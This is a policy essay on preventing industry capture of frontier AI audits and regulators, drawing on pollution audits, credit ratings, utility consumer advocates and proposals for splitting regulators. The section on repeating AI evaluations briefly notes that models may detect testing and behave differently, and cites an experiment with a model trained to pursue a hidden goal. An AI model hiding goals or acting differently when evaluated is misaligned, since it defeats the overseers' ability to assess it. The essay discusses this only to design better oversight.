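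*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a typical textile plant cost around $800. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the board's cooperation, the researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, and randomly moved about half of them to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

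1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover real testing and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings. These back-checks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.
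4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the two readings for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They then averaged the scores across pollutants. A score of zero meant the auditor's results matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

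Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The approximate results were:

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 56% |
| Reformed | 67% | 62% |

In the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors in the ordinary system also tended to invent numbers that would not attract attention. For airborne particles, they reported 73 percent of readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the back-checks, only 19 percent fell in that range and 59 percent were over the limit.

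Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. These firms generally reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the reform did not work just by attracting auditors who were more honest. This is encouraging for AI, where a regulator would have few auditors to choose from.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the comparison group. The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

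Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain this. It rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. An honest audit gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on it.

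Extra inspections had much less effect. The researchers had also arranged for retired board staff to visit some plants more often, which raised inspections from about two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) found that these plants received more citations but did not significantly reduce their pollution. A fuller analysis by the same researchers in 2018 found only a slight improvement in compliance.

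### Which parts of the reform mattered?

The experiment had too few plants to test each change separately, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that paying auditors bonuses for accuracy helped. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, while it stayed flat at other plants. But the bonuses began at the same time for everyone in the reformed system, so something else could have caused the jump.

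Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, back-checks would do little because auditors known to be lenient would keep attracting customers. Random assignment would also do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of testing. A government that copies only the cheapest part should therefore not expect the same results.

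The experiment also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors if it had run longer. The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they say these figures are far from definitive.

In 2015 the Gujarat board changed its rules to assign auditors at random, according to J-PAL, the research network that Duflo co-founded. Nobody seems to have published a new comparison of audits with back-checks since then, so it is unclear whether the reports have stayed accurate.

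### Credit ratings

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that the problem extends beyond cheap audits in a state with weak enforcement. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but the main agencies began charging the borrowers instead, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974.

In 2012 John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds from the 1970s. When only Moody's charged borrowers, it gave higher ratings than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging them in 1974, its ratings rose to match. They rose only for bonds where it had more to gain from giving higher ratings, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. Standard & Poor's may have changed in other ways in 1974, but those changes would have to explain why its ratings rose only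 for those bonds.

Duflo and colleagues cite a more recent study in which Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared a rating agency paid by borrowers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake. Xia later found that Standard & Poor's ratings of a company became more informative after the investor-paid agency began rating it too, so a second rating that the company has not bought can apparently improve the first.

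Insurers or large business customers could pay for a second opinion on an AI model. They would probably care more about whether the model is reliable at work than whether it could help a stranger make a weapon, so they could not replace a public regulator. Investors' interests can also differ from the public's. For example, a fund allowed to hold only highly rated bonds may welcome a generous rating.

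In May 2010 the United States Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, rather than letting borrowers choose the agency. The final law ordered a study instead, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up such a system.

### Making companies change auditors

Mandatory rotation is a milder reform that forces a company to change auditors after a set number of years. The European Union generally requires this of listed companies after ten years, although countries can allow extensions. The United States requires only the partner in charge of an audit to change, not the firm. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of rotating firms when Congress was reforming auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

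Since 1975, Italy has required companies to change audit firms periodically, and a firm could serve up to three three-year terms. Mara Cameran and two colleagues found that auditors became more cautious in their last term, when the company could no longer reappoint them. This supports the idea that the hope of being rehired makes auditors lenient. But Cameran and another group of colleagues found that the quality of audited accounts was lower in the first three years after a change, probably because the new firm was still learning the business. South Korea required rotation for several years from 2006, and Soo Young Kwon and colleagues found that audits took more hours and cost more without becoming significantly better.

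Rotation has a limited effect because the company still chooses the next auditor. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop false reporting. South Korea now generally requires listed companies that have chosen their own auditors for six years to accept one assigned by the financial regulator for the next three. An earlier study of Korean companies by Jeong-Bon Kim and Cheong Yi found fewer signs of manipulated earnings where the regulator had assigned the auditor. But the regulator assigned auditors mainly to companies it was worried about, and their managers may have behaved better because they knew they were under suspicion.

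An AI auditor, too, would need time to learn how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields. For AI, a three-year term without reappointment would be reasonable, as long as the regulator did not replace every auditor in the same year.

### Who picks the auditor under the new AI rules

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. From 2028 a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's results.

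These rules prevent the crudest deals, but a developer can obey them and still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. If an auditor earns $3 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for ten years, it has $30 million at stake, whether or not its contract ties its pay to results.

The Illinois auditor also has limited power. It checks whether the developer complied with the law's safety and disclosure requirements, including the duty to follow a safety plan that the developer writes. An honest audit could therefore approve a developer that followed a weak plan. The auditor must get access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying. The report goes to the developer, which can redact trade secrets and other sensitive information before sending it to the state. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort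 to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for companies of this size.

California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, does not require any developer to be audited. The final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, and procedures for suspending them. The company being assessed may pay the auditor "at reasonable market rates", but the payment may not depend on the results. A market rate can give little protection, as in Gujarat, where it was too low to pay for the tests.

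Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a public register of AI auditors. A summary published by the news outlet CalMatters adds that registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and that the state can remove auditors who break the rules. The ban on job negotiations does not address auditors' need to win the next contract.

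Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. The promise is part of an accord that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. Each company will hire its own auditor and faces no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

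| | Gujarat reform | Illinois | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No | No, but six companies have promised one |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Random assignment | Developer | Company being assessed | Each company |
| Who pays? | Central pool, fixed fee | Developer | Company being assessed | Presumably each company |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Yes, 20% of readings | Not required | Not required | Nothing announced |
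| Does accuracy affect pay? | Yes, in the second year | Not required | Not required | Nothing announced |

None of the three American arrangements includes any of the four parts of the Gujarat reform. They resemble the system the reform replaced, which also had qualified auditors and penalties for false reports. AI auditors may still behave better than Gujarat's did, because they face more public scrutiny and, as a small and visible group, have more reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but point out that it was not enough to keep American audits and credit ratings reliable.

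A frontier AI regulator could fairly easily stop developers from choosing their auditors and paying them directly. It could assign the auditors itself, excluding any with ties to the company being audited, and pay them from the levy on developers. If only four groups were qualified to audit five developers, the regulator would have few options for random assignment, but developers would still be unable to choose their own auditors.

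### Repeating an AI evaluation

Back-checks would be harder to copy. If the regulator repeats each of *n* evaluations with probability *p*, the chance that it repeats at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Gujarat's rate of 20 percent, the regulator has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of repeating at least one of five evaluations. That would worry an auditor who had falsified all five, but one who had falsified only one would face just a 20 percent chance that the regulator repeats it.

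A repeat evaluation may also fail to expose a false report. If it exposes one only half the time, the chance of catching an auditor who falsified all five evaluations falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and the chance of catching one who falsified a single evaluation falls to 10 percent. If falsifying that one evaluation helped the auditor keep a $3 million contract, being caught would have to cost it more than $30 million for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. Losing its licence might cost a large firm that much, but a small firm could close rather than bear such a loss.

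Because there are so few evaluations, the regulator should repeat part of every one. Suppose an evaluation consists of 50 separate tests and the regulator repeats 10 of them at random. If the auditor falsified five tests, the sample has about a 69 percent chance of including at least one of them. Repeating several tests from each evaluation is also closer to what happened in Gujarat, where the researchers could compare many readings from each auditor.

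Pollution is much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same equipment and procedures, and the limit for airborne particles was a simple number. No agreed unit exists for how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Test results depend on how the testers phrase their questions, what tools they give the model and how much computing power they use. A second team may therefore find a danger the first one missed because it is more skilled, even if the first team was honest.

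An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so repeating a test once proves little. The developer may have changed the model since the first test, or trained it on questions from that test. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently. When one test has shown that a model has a dangerous ability, a second test that finds nothing does not show that the ability is absent.

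Some of these problems have practical solutions. Developers could be required to keep an exact copy of every model they submit, and auditors to record every test. The regulator could then rerun some of those tests many times on the same copy, which would show whether the auditor had reported the results honestly. A different team could design new tests to check whether the auditor had tried hard enough.

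The regulator could also plant flaws for auditors to find. The economist David Rahman argues that an employer can check a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reports it. For pollution audits, Duflo and colleagues consider back-checks, which repeat the auditor's measurements, a good substitute. In AI, planting a flaw may be easier than repeating a measurement. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, but the fourth, which had less access to the model and its training data, did not.

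A regulator could base auditors' bonuses on how many planted flaws they found. It would have to vary the flaws, or auditors would learn to look only for familiar ones. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than accidental ones, so a good score would not prove that an auditor could find every real danger.

### Competing private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private bodies a much larger role. In their "regulatory markets", the government would set required results, such as a maximum acceptable risk of accidents. It would license several private regulators, and every developer would have to buy the services of one. That regulator would write detailed rules and check that the developer followed them, while the government would check whether the private regulators were achieving the required results.

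The case for letting developers choose among private regulators is that governments struggle to hire AI experts and are slow to change their rules. A private regulator could pay higher salaries and would have a commercial reason to invent better tests, because developers would prefer a regulator that could establish safety faster and with less disruption. If one regulator's methods worked badly, developers could switch to another without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

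But developers might also prefer a regulator that asks fewer questions. This has happened with vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where drivers choose among private garages. In 2013 Victor Bennett and colleagues found that garages with more local competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed. The incentive to be lenient would be stronger in frontier AI because there are so few customers. A private regulator with two equally large customers would lose half its income if one left.

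Hadfield and Clark expect the government to prevent this by taking away the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the required results. That could work for common accidents, such as car crashes, but it would work badly for catastrophes. If a lenient regulator raised the yearly chance of a disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 100, the government would have to wait a century, on average, to see one. The government would therefore need to judge private regulators by the quality of their work, which brings back the problem of repeating evaluations.

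Using a mathematical model, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han found in 2023 that government payments to private regulators could backfire if made only for catching unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave well when regulators were watching closely, and the regulators would then earn nothing for their effort. The researchers recommend paying regulators unless they miss a danger they should have found. The Gujarat bonuses similarly rewarded accuracy, not the number of violations.

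California considered a version of regulatory markets before passing SB 813 in its present form. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early draft that would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by models certified by a state-approved private regulator. Another draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the person suing showed otherwise. Ball's 2025 framework similarly offers developers some protection from lawsuits in exchange for certification.

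Legal protection would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also make a lenient certifier much more valuable to them. Someone harmed by a badly tested model might be worse off than if nobody had certified it. Under the final version of SB 813, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case.

If Congress did license private regulators, it would be safer for a public agency to assign them to developers and check their work. Assigning them would remove much of the commercial pressure that is supposed to make private regulators innovate. The agency could restore some of that pressure by giving more assignments to the regulators that find the most flaws planted to test them.

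## Arranging for the regulator's decisions to be challenged

An outside auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but the regulator still decides how to respond. If officials hear only the developer's case, backed by the best data and the most lawyers, even well-meaning ones will tend to side with the developer. Adversarial review formally assigns someone to contest the regulator's decisions or the industry's case. It can take several forms, and researchers have measured the effects of very few of them.

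| Form | What the challenger can do | Evidence that it limits industry influence |
|---|---|---|
| Funded public advocate | See the company's filings, take part in hearings, appeal to a court | Fairly good for electricity prices, none for safety |
| Assigned dissenter inside the agency | Argue against the decision that colleagues favour | None from regulators |
| Outside scientific committee | Review the data and give public advice | Some on how agencies respond, little on capture |
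| Independent accident investigator | Find causes and criticise the regulator | Individual cases |
| State and local officials | Comment on draft rules | Suggestive, from one department |
| Court review | Cancel a decision | Mostly argument |
| Central review by the White House | Send a rule back or demand changes | Mostly argument, and some evidence against |

### Public advocates in electricity regulation

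In most of the United States, a state commission decides how much an electric utility may charge. When its costs rise, the utility usually asks for a rate review. The commission then sets the return on equity, the profit that shareholders may earn on their investment. Between 1970 and 2003, 33 states created a publicly funded consumer advocate to take part in these reviews, partly because people feared that utilities had captured the commissions.

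The advocate has no decision-making power, but it has a right to see everything the utility files, and it can call its own witnesses and appeal to the state courts. Commissioners can't just ignore it, because a court may overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence. In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison asked Illinois for a return of 11 percent. The state's Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method and argued for substantially less. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, slightly below the 10.19 percent that its own staff had recommended.

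Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, examined all 1,349 major rate reviews of electric utilities from 1980 to 2007. Commissions in states with a consumer advocate allowed returns that were 0.45 percentage points lower on average. For the average utility in 2007, that came to $7.9 million a year, or 3.7 percent of its operating income. The average advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and cost $1 million to $2 million a year. Utilities in states with advocates were also 14 percentage points less likely to have a rate review in any given year, perhaps because they controlled their costs better or put off requests they expected the advocate to fight.

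States that create advocates may already be tougher on utilities. Fremeth and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing each state with itself over time. But only 17 states created an advocate in 1980 or later, and 13 of those did so by 1984, so for most of them the study has just a few years of data from before the advocate existed. The researchers also used an instrumental variable, whether a state had an ombudsman to handle citizens' complaints about government, and found a larger effect, of 0.83 points. However, a state that creates an ombudsman may also appoint commissioners who favour consumers, which would lower returns with or without an advocate.

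The lower returns that advocates won are also an improvement only if commissions had been too generous. If the earlier returns were about right, utilities may now invest too little. Fremeth and colleagues treat their result as evidence that legislatures can tilt an agency toward a favoured group, which is not quite the same as preventing capture. Households gained about $6 a year from lower profits and about $42 from costs shifted to business customers, though the second estimate covers years in which only three states created an advocate.

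When an advocate argues for a 10 percent return on equity and a utility for 11, commissioners can settle on a number in between. AI safety has no equivalent number, and a regulator could not compromise that way on whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The procedure for challenging decisions is therefore more likely to carry over to AI than the size of its effect. An AI advocate would also need access to the evidence, money for experts, and a regulator that has to give reasons for its decisions.

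### Advocates in Washington and in insurance

Federal advocates have a worse record than state ones. *Perilous Proxies* (Stein 2012) examines short-lived offices from the 1970s, such as the Office of Rail Public Counsel, that represented consumers before federal agencies. State advocates do better when they are independent of politicians, but Stein concludes that independence seems to have made federal advocates less effective, and that they need to be accountable to the consumers they represent. There were too few federal advocates to be sure of this.

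Schwarcz's chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* (2013), distinguishes government advocates from programmes that help private groups take part, for instance by paying their costs. It compares three programmes in insurance: a state advocate in Texas, California's payments to groups that contest insurers' rates, and consumer representatives at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body. Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, report that Schwarcz saw considerable potential in several of these and thought the two most successful kinds might work especially well together. Such programmes work best when the representatives share a purpose and their organisations have both legitimacy and expertise. These are case studies, so they cannot measure the size of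 the effect.

The Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel (OPIC) can object to insurers' filings and intervene as a party in rate hearings. OPIC (2024) says that its 12 staff reviewed almost 1,500 filings in a year and estimates that they saved consumers $14.7 million, nearly $15 for every dollar of its budget. The workload left about two working days of staff time for each filing. According to Claims Journal (2008), insurers' trade associations once backed a proposal to end the office's separate status. The state insurance department, whose decisions the office contests, opposed the proposal, and the office stayed separate.

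The NAIC's representatives had much less money. In PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned By Insurers* (2009), one of them pointed out that the association's whole budget for consumer participation, $120,000, was less than the salary of a single industry lobbyist. Most were volunteers. Schwarcz, who was one himself, said they had other jobs and could not spend much time pressing their views between meetings.

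California pays challengers better, but case by case. A group that contests an insurer's rates can recover its costs from the insurer, which passes them on to customers. Insurers complain that this encourages groups such as Consumer Watchdog to fight every filing. The group's director replies that consumers pay less as a result (Los Angeles Times, *He claims to have saved California homeowners billions*). The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a free-market think tank, blames the system for delays, noting that California ranked 49th among the states in the number of homeowners' rate filings from 2018 to 2022. But the number could also be low because insurers ask for fewer increases when they expect opposition, as electric utilities seem to do.

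California's insurance commissioner has proposed rules that would restrict these challenges. The Daily Journal opinion piece *How California's insurance chief is quieting consumers to boost industry profits* describes the rules as aimed at his most persistent critic. A regulator should not be able to write the rules for the people who challenge it, whatever its motive.

### Dissenters, scientists and investigators

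Kwak suggested placing independent "devil's advocates" inside agencies to argue for contrary views. Moss and Carpenter include this in their list of ways to prevent capture, but nobody seems to have tested it in a regulator. In a laboratory experiment published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people who only played the part. An assigned dissenter at an AI regulator might also make only a token effort, especially if her promotion depended on the manager she had to contradict. Protecting testers who really disagree may be more useful. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an employee can file a "differing professional opinion", which a separate panel reviews.

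Outside scientists can check an agency's data and methods. The FDA asks committees of experts to discuss some drugs in public and vote on them. Audrey Zhang and two colleagues found that the agency disagreed with about 22 percent of these committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was usually stricter than the committee when it did.

In November 2020, an FDA advisory committee voted on whether the main trial of Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, could serve as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voting members said no, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June. Three committee members resigned, and a congressional investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with Biogen. The committee could not stop the approval, but its public vote made the decision much harder to overlook.

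Committee members can have conflicts of interest too. Genevieve Pham-Kanter found in 2014 that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, while those with ties to several competitors showed no such bias. An AI regulator would have trouble finding experts without ties to AI companies, even in universities.

An accident investigator challenges the regulator after something has gone wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but writes no safety rules, so it can blame the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) without blaming itself. It found that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed to the 737 MAX panel blowout in January 2024. The transportation secretary must answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. An investigator of AI accidents could also study near misses, but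 it would not protect against a first catastrophe.

*Afterword to Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Whitehouse and Leach, 2013) mentions a different kind of investigator, an inspector general for regulatory capture. Whitehouse has promoted the idea as a US senator. Inspectors general usually look for fraud and misconduct. Such an inspector could investigate why a regulator keeps agreeing with the developers, but would be less suited to arguing about a particular model.

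### State officials, courts and the White House

In *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, Yackee (2013) distinguishes influence over an agency from control of it, and counts only control as capture. She thinks comments from state and local officials to the Department of Transportation may have acted as a "foil" to business, though she could not observe what would have happened without them. Officials in California and Illinois will receive incident reports or audits from AI developers and may know things that federal officials do not. If Congress overrides these states' laws, it could still give their officials a formal role in federal decisions.

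The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill argues that courts limit capture because judges with lifetime tenure are hard to influence and can recognise a decision that rests on weak evidence. But a court acts only after the decision, and only if someone with standing, meaning a legal right to sue, brings a case. The standing requirement would usually favour AI developers, because a company whose model has been blocked is losing money and can easily show the injury needed to sue. A person whose risk of dying in an engineered epidemic has risen very slightly because the regulator approved a dangerous model probably cannot. Inaction is even harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court has presumed since 1985 that courts cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. A strict AI regulator would therefore face lawsuits that a lenient one would mostly avoid.

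The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews agencies' important rules before they take effect, largely by checking their costs and benefits. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that the office is hard to capture because it deals with every industry, and they want it to question agencies' failures to act as well. Their argument is reasonable, but Haeder and Yackee found evidence against it: rules were more likely to change during the office's review when only businesses had lobbied.

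Central review can also delay rules without improving them. In a 2013 report for a federal advisory agency, Curtis Copeland found that reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, but 140 days in the first half of 2013. Agency officials told him that one reason was reluctance to issue controversial rules before the 2012 election. The office also would not normally review the approval of a model, because it reviews rules rather than decisions about single products.

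Some forms of challenge may help industry. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* points out that Congress, presidents and courts have imposed dozens of new procedural requirements on agencies over 30 years, and that these can make even committed regulators ineffective. A developer that wanted weak rules might therefore welcome another layer of review.

### Who supplies the evidence on AI rules

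Anyone can challenge a draft federal rule by commenting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. Businesses sent more comments than any other group, but universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies did.

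Tran and colleagues found little evidence that companies capture AI regulators through public comments alone. This is only partly reassuring, because the study counted citations and could not measure influence. It also left out supplementary attachments, and its business category was not limited to frontier developers. A developer's most valuable evidence is its unpublished test results, which would not show up as citations to outside research. Companies can also lobby officials privately before an agency publishes a draft.

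Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 38 made 55 percent of all references to work from the commenter's own organisation. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, so a regulator that checked only companies' evidence for self-interest would miss most of them.

A nonprofit's comment may also reflect a company's views. In a 2021 study, Marianne Bertrand and four other economists matched companies' charitable donations with comments on federal rules. Soon after receiving a donation, a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the donor, and its comments were more like the donor's. Agencies' explanations of their final rules were also closer to a company's comments when nonprofits it had recently funded had also commented. Companies may give to groups that already agree with them, but officials could still mistake these comments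 for independent support. An AI regulator should require commenters to disclose any recent money from developers or from foundations with a stake in the rule.

A regulator may receive good evidence and still not act on it. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court.

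### An advocate for frontier AI

Outsiders already give AI regulators plenty of published research, but they cannot contest a developer's confidential test results or make the regulator answer them before it allows a model to be released. A public advocate with the right powers could do both.

The advocate should argue for the people a model might harm. The developer will argue for releasing it, and Schwarcz's work suggests that representatives need a clear common purpose. Start-ups harmed by unnecessarily strict rules would need someone else to represent them, perhaps the federal antitrust agencies, which already comment on other agencies' rules.

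Congress would have to give the advocate an explicit right to take part in every release decision and to appeal it. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that a Labor Department official could not appeal a benefits decision, because the law allowed appeals by people "adversely affected" by a decision and did not clearly include him. Judges may also be uneasy about one part of the executive branch suing another, so the law should let state attorneys general bring the same appeal if they can show standing.

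The advocate should see everything the regulator sees, including confidential evaluations, and be able to request further tests. If a review normally took about 40 days, the procedure could work like this:

1. On day 1, the developer sends its submission to the regulator and the advocate.
2. On day 40, the regulator gives the advocate its draft decision and its testers' written conclusions.
3. By day 50, the advocate files its objections. If it has none, the regulator can decide at once.
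4. By day 60, the regulator answers each objection in writing and decides. If it needs longer, the developer has to wait for the reply before releasing the model.

The advocate would have no veto, because a veto would make it a second regulator and give developers another body to capture. But if the regulator's reply ignored an important test result, the advocate could ask a court to suspend the release. Since agencies can answer comments without changing their decisions, the regulator should report each year how often an objection led to a new test, a condition or a refusal.

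A budget of $10 million a year would pay for 20 staff at $350,000 each and leave $3 million for outside experts and computing power. That is 5 percent of a $200 million regulator's budget, though at least five times what the average utility advocate cost in 2009. The money should come from the levy on developers as a separate fixed sum, so that the regulator could not cut it after an awkward objection. Unlike California's payments for each case, a fixed budget gives the advocate no reason to fight over a safe model. The advocate would also have to choose its cases. New Hampshire's utility advocate does this by spending most of its resources on cases that set important precedents or would have especially large effects.

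Governors appoint the utility advocate in 15 states and attorneys general do so in seven. For AI, the president could choose the advocate from a shortlist drawn up by a bipartisan group of state attorneys general, most of whom are elected. This would give the advocate some of the accountability that Stein thinks a federal one needs. Neither the head of the regulator nor the commerce secretary should make the choice. A deputy should take over automatically if the post is vacant, because opponents can weaken a watchdog by leaving it without a leader. Stein gives the example of Elizabeth Warren, whom the Senate would not confirm as head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Some commentators attributed this to opposition from financial companies.

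Safety campaigners could capture the advocate, just as they could capture the regulator, but a captured advocate would do less harm because it could only argue and appeal.

### Delay and secrecy

Developers would object that the advocate slows them down. Under this timetable, an objection would normally add at most 20 days. If the advocate contested five of the 20 models the regulator reviewed each year, the average delay would be at most five days per model. Lawsuits could take much longer, so a court should suspend a release only if the advocate shows that it is likely to win and that releasing the model before the ruling would be dangerous. If the advocate missed its deadline, the regulator could go ahead without it. Developers should also be able to fix a security flaw immediately and let the advocate review the change afterwards.

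Secrecy is a harder problem, because an evaluation might describe how a model helped testers to plan a biological attack, and details of how a model works are valuable to competitors and foreign spies. But if the regulator had 60 testers with access to this material, giving access to eight of the advocate's staff would increase the number of readers by only about 13 percent. The advocate's staff could read the files on the regulator's own machines and face the same penalties for leaks as the testers.

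American courts already hear some opposing arguments in secret. Since 2015, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, has been able to call on outside lawyers with security clearances to argue for privacy and civil liberties. The court largely decides when to use them, but an advocate who challenges an AI regulator's decisions should be able to choose which cases to take.

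If the advocate and the regulator argue in secret, journalists and independent scientists cannot judge who was right. The regulator should therefore publish the advocate's objections and its own replies within a month of each decision, with dangerous technical details removed. The advocate should be able to contest those cuts, since the regulator could otherwise use them to hide an embarrassing mistake.

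## Deciding how many regulators there are and who controls them

An advocate can argue against a regulator's decision but can't make the decision. Congress could go further and give two regulators the power to block a model, so that a developer would have to win over both. Congress also has to decide who can hire and fire the people in charge, since a president can capture a regulator as easily as an industry can.

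### The argument for splitting a regulator

Laffont and Martimort (1999) argue in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* that a government can make capture harder by dividing a regulator's tasks and information-gathering among several regulators. They assume that officials are self-interested and would hide a problem if paid enough. Splitting the work helps because each official then has less information that a company would pay to keep hidden.

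A simplified example, using invented numbers rather than Laffont and Tirole's own mathematics, shows how this could work. Suppose releasing a model is worth $10 million to its developer, and either a dangerous capability or weak security would stop the release. As in their model, a favour is worth less to an official than it costs the developer, in this case half as much. A single regulator that finds a problem can demand the full $10 million for its silence. That would be worth $5 million to its officials, so Congress has to make an honest report worth more than that to them.

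Now suppose that one regulator tests capabilities, another inspects security, and neither knows what the other has found. If both find problems and each demands $10 million, the developer will refuse to pay $20 million for a release worth $10 million. To be sure of a deal, each regulator can ask for only $5 million, which is worth $2.5 million to its officials. A reward just above $2.5 million is therefore enough to keep each regulator honest. When only one of them finds a problem, Congress pays half as much as before to keep it honest.

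The result depends on officials making only offers that the company is sure to accept, as Laffont and Martimort state. An official who thought there was an 80 percent chance that the other regulator had found nothing would do better to gamble on the full $10 million. That would bring her $4 million on average, so Congress would save much less. It would save nothing if the two regulators shared their findings and bargained together. In a related model from Martimort's *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999), having two regulators reduces the company's profit from what only it knows, but also makes the outcome less efficient.

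The usual objection to splitting a regulator is that it spreads experts too thinly. If five of a regulator's 60 testers understand biological weapons, two regulators that both have to judge that risk would get two or three each, and one resignation could leave a serious gap. *The architecture of supervision* (2019), a European Central Bank working paper, notes that one large bank supervisor can spread its costs and see more of the industry, but that it is further from the banks and may lack local supervisors' specialised knowledge.

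### Two examiners for the same bank

In the United States, state-chartered banks have both a state and a federal regulator. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, the two take turns examining most of the healthier banks every 12 or 18 months. A bank cannot arrange to get the more lenient examiner when it is in trouble, so comparing the two regulators' examinations is almost like running an experiment.

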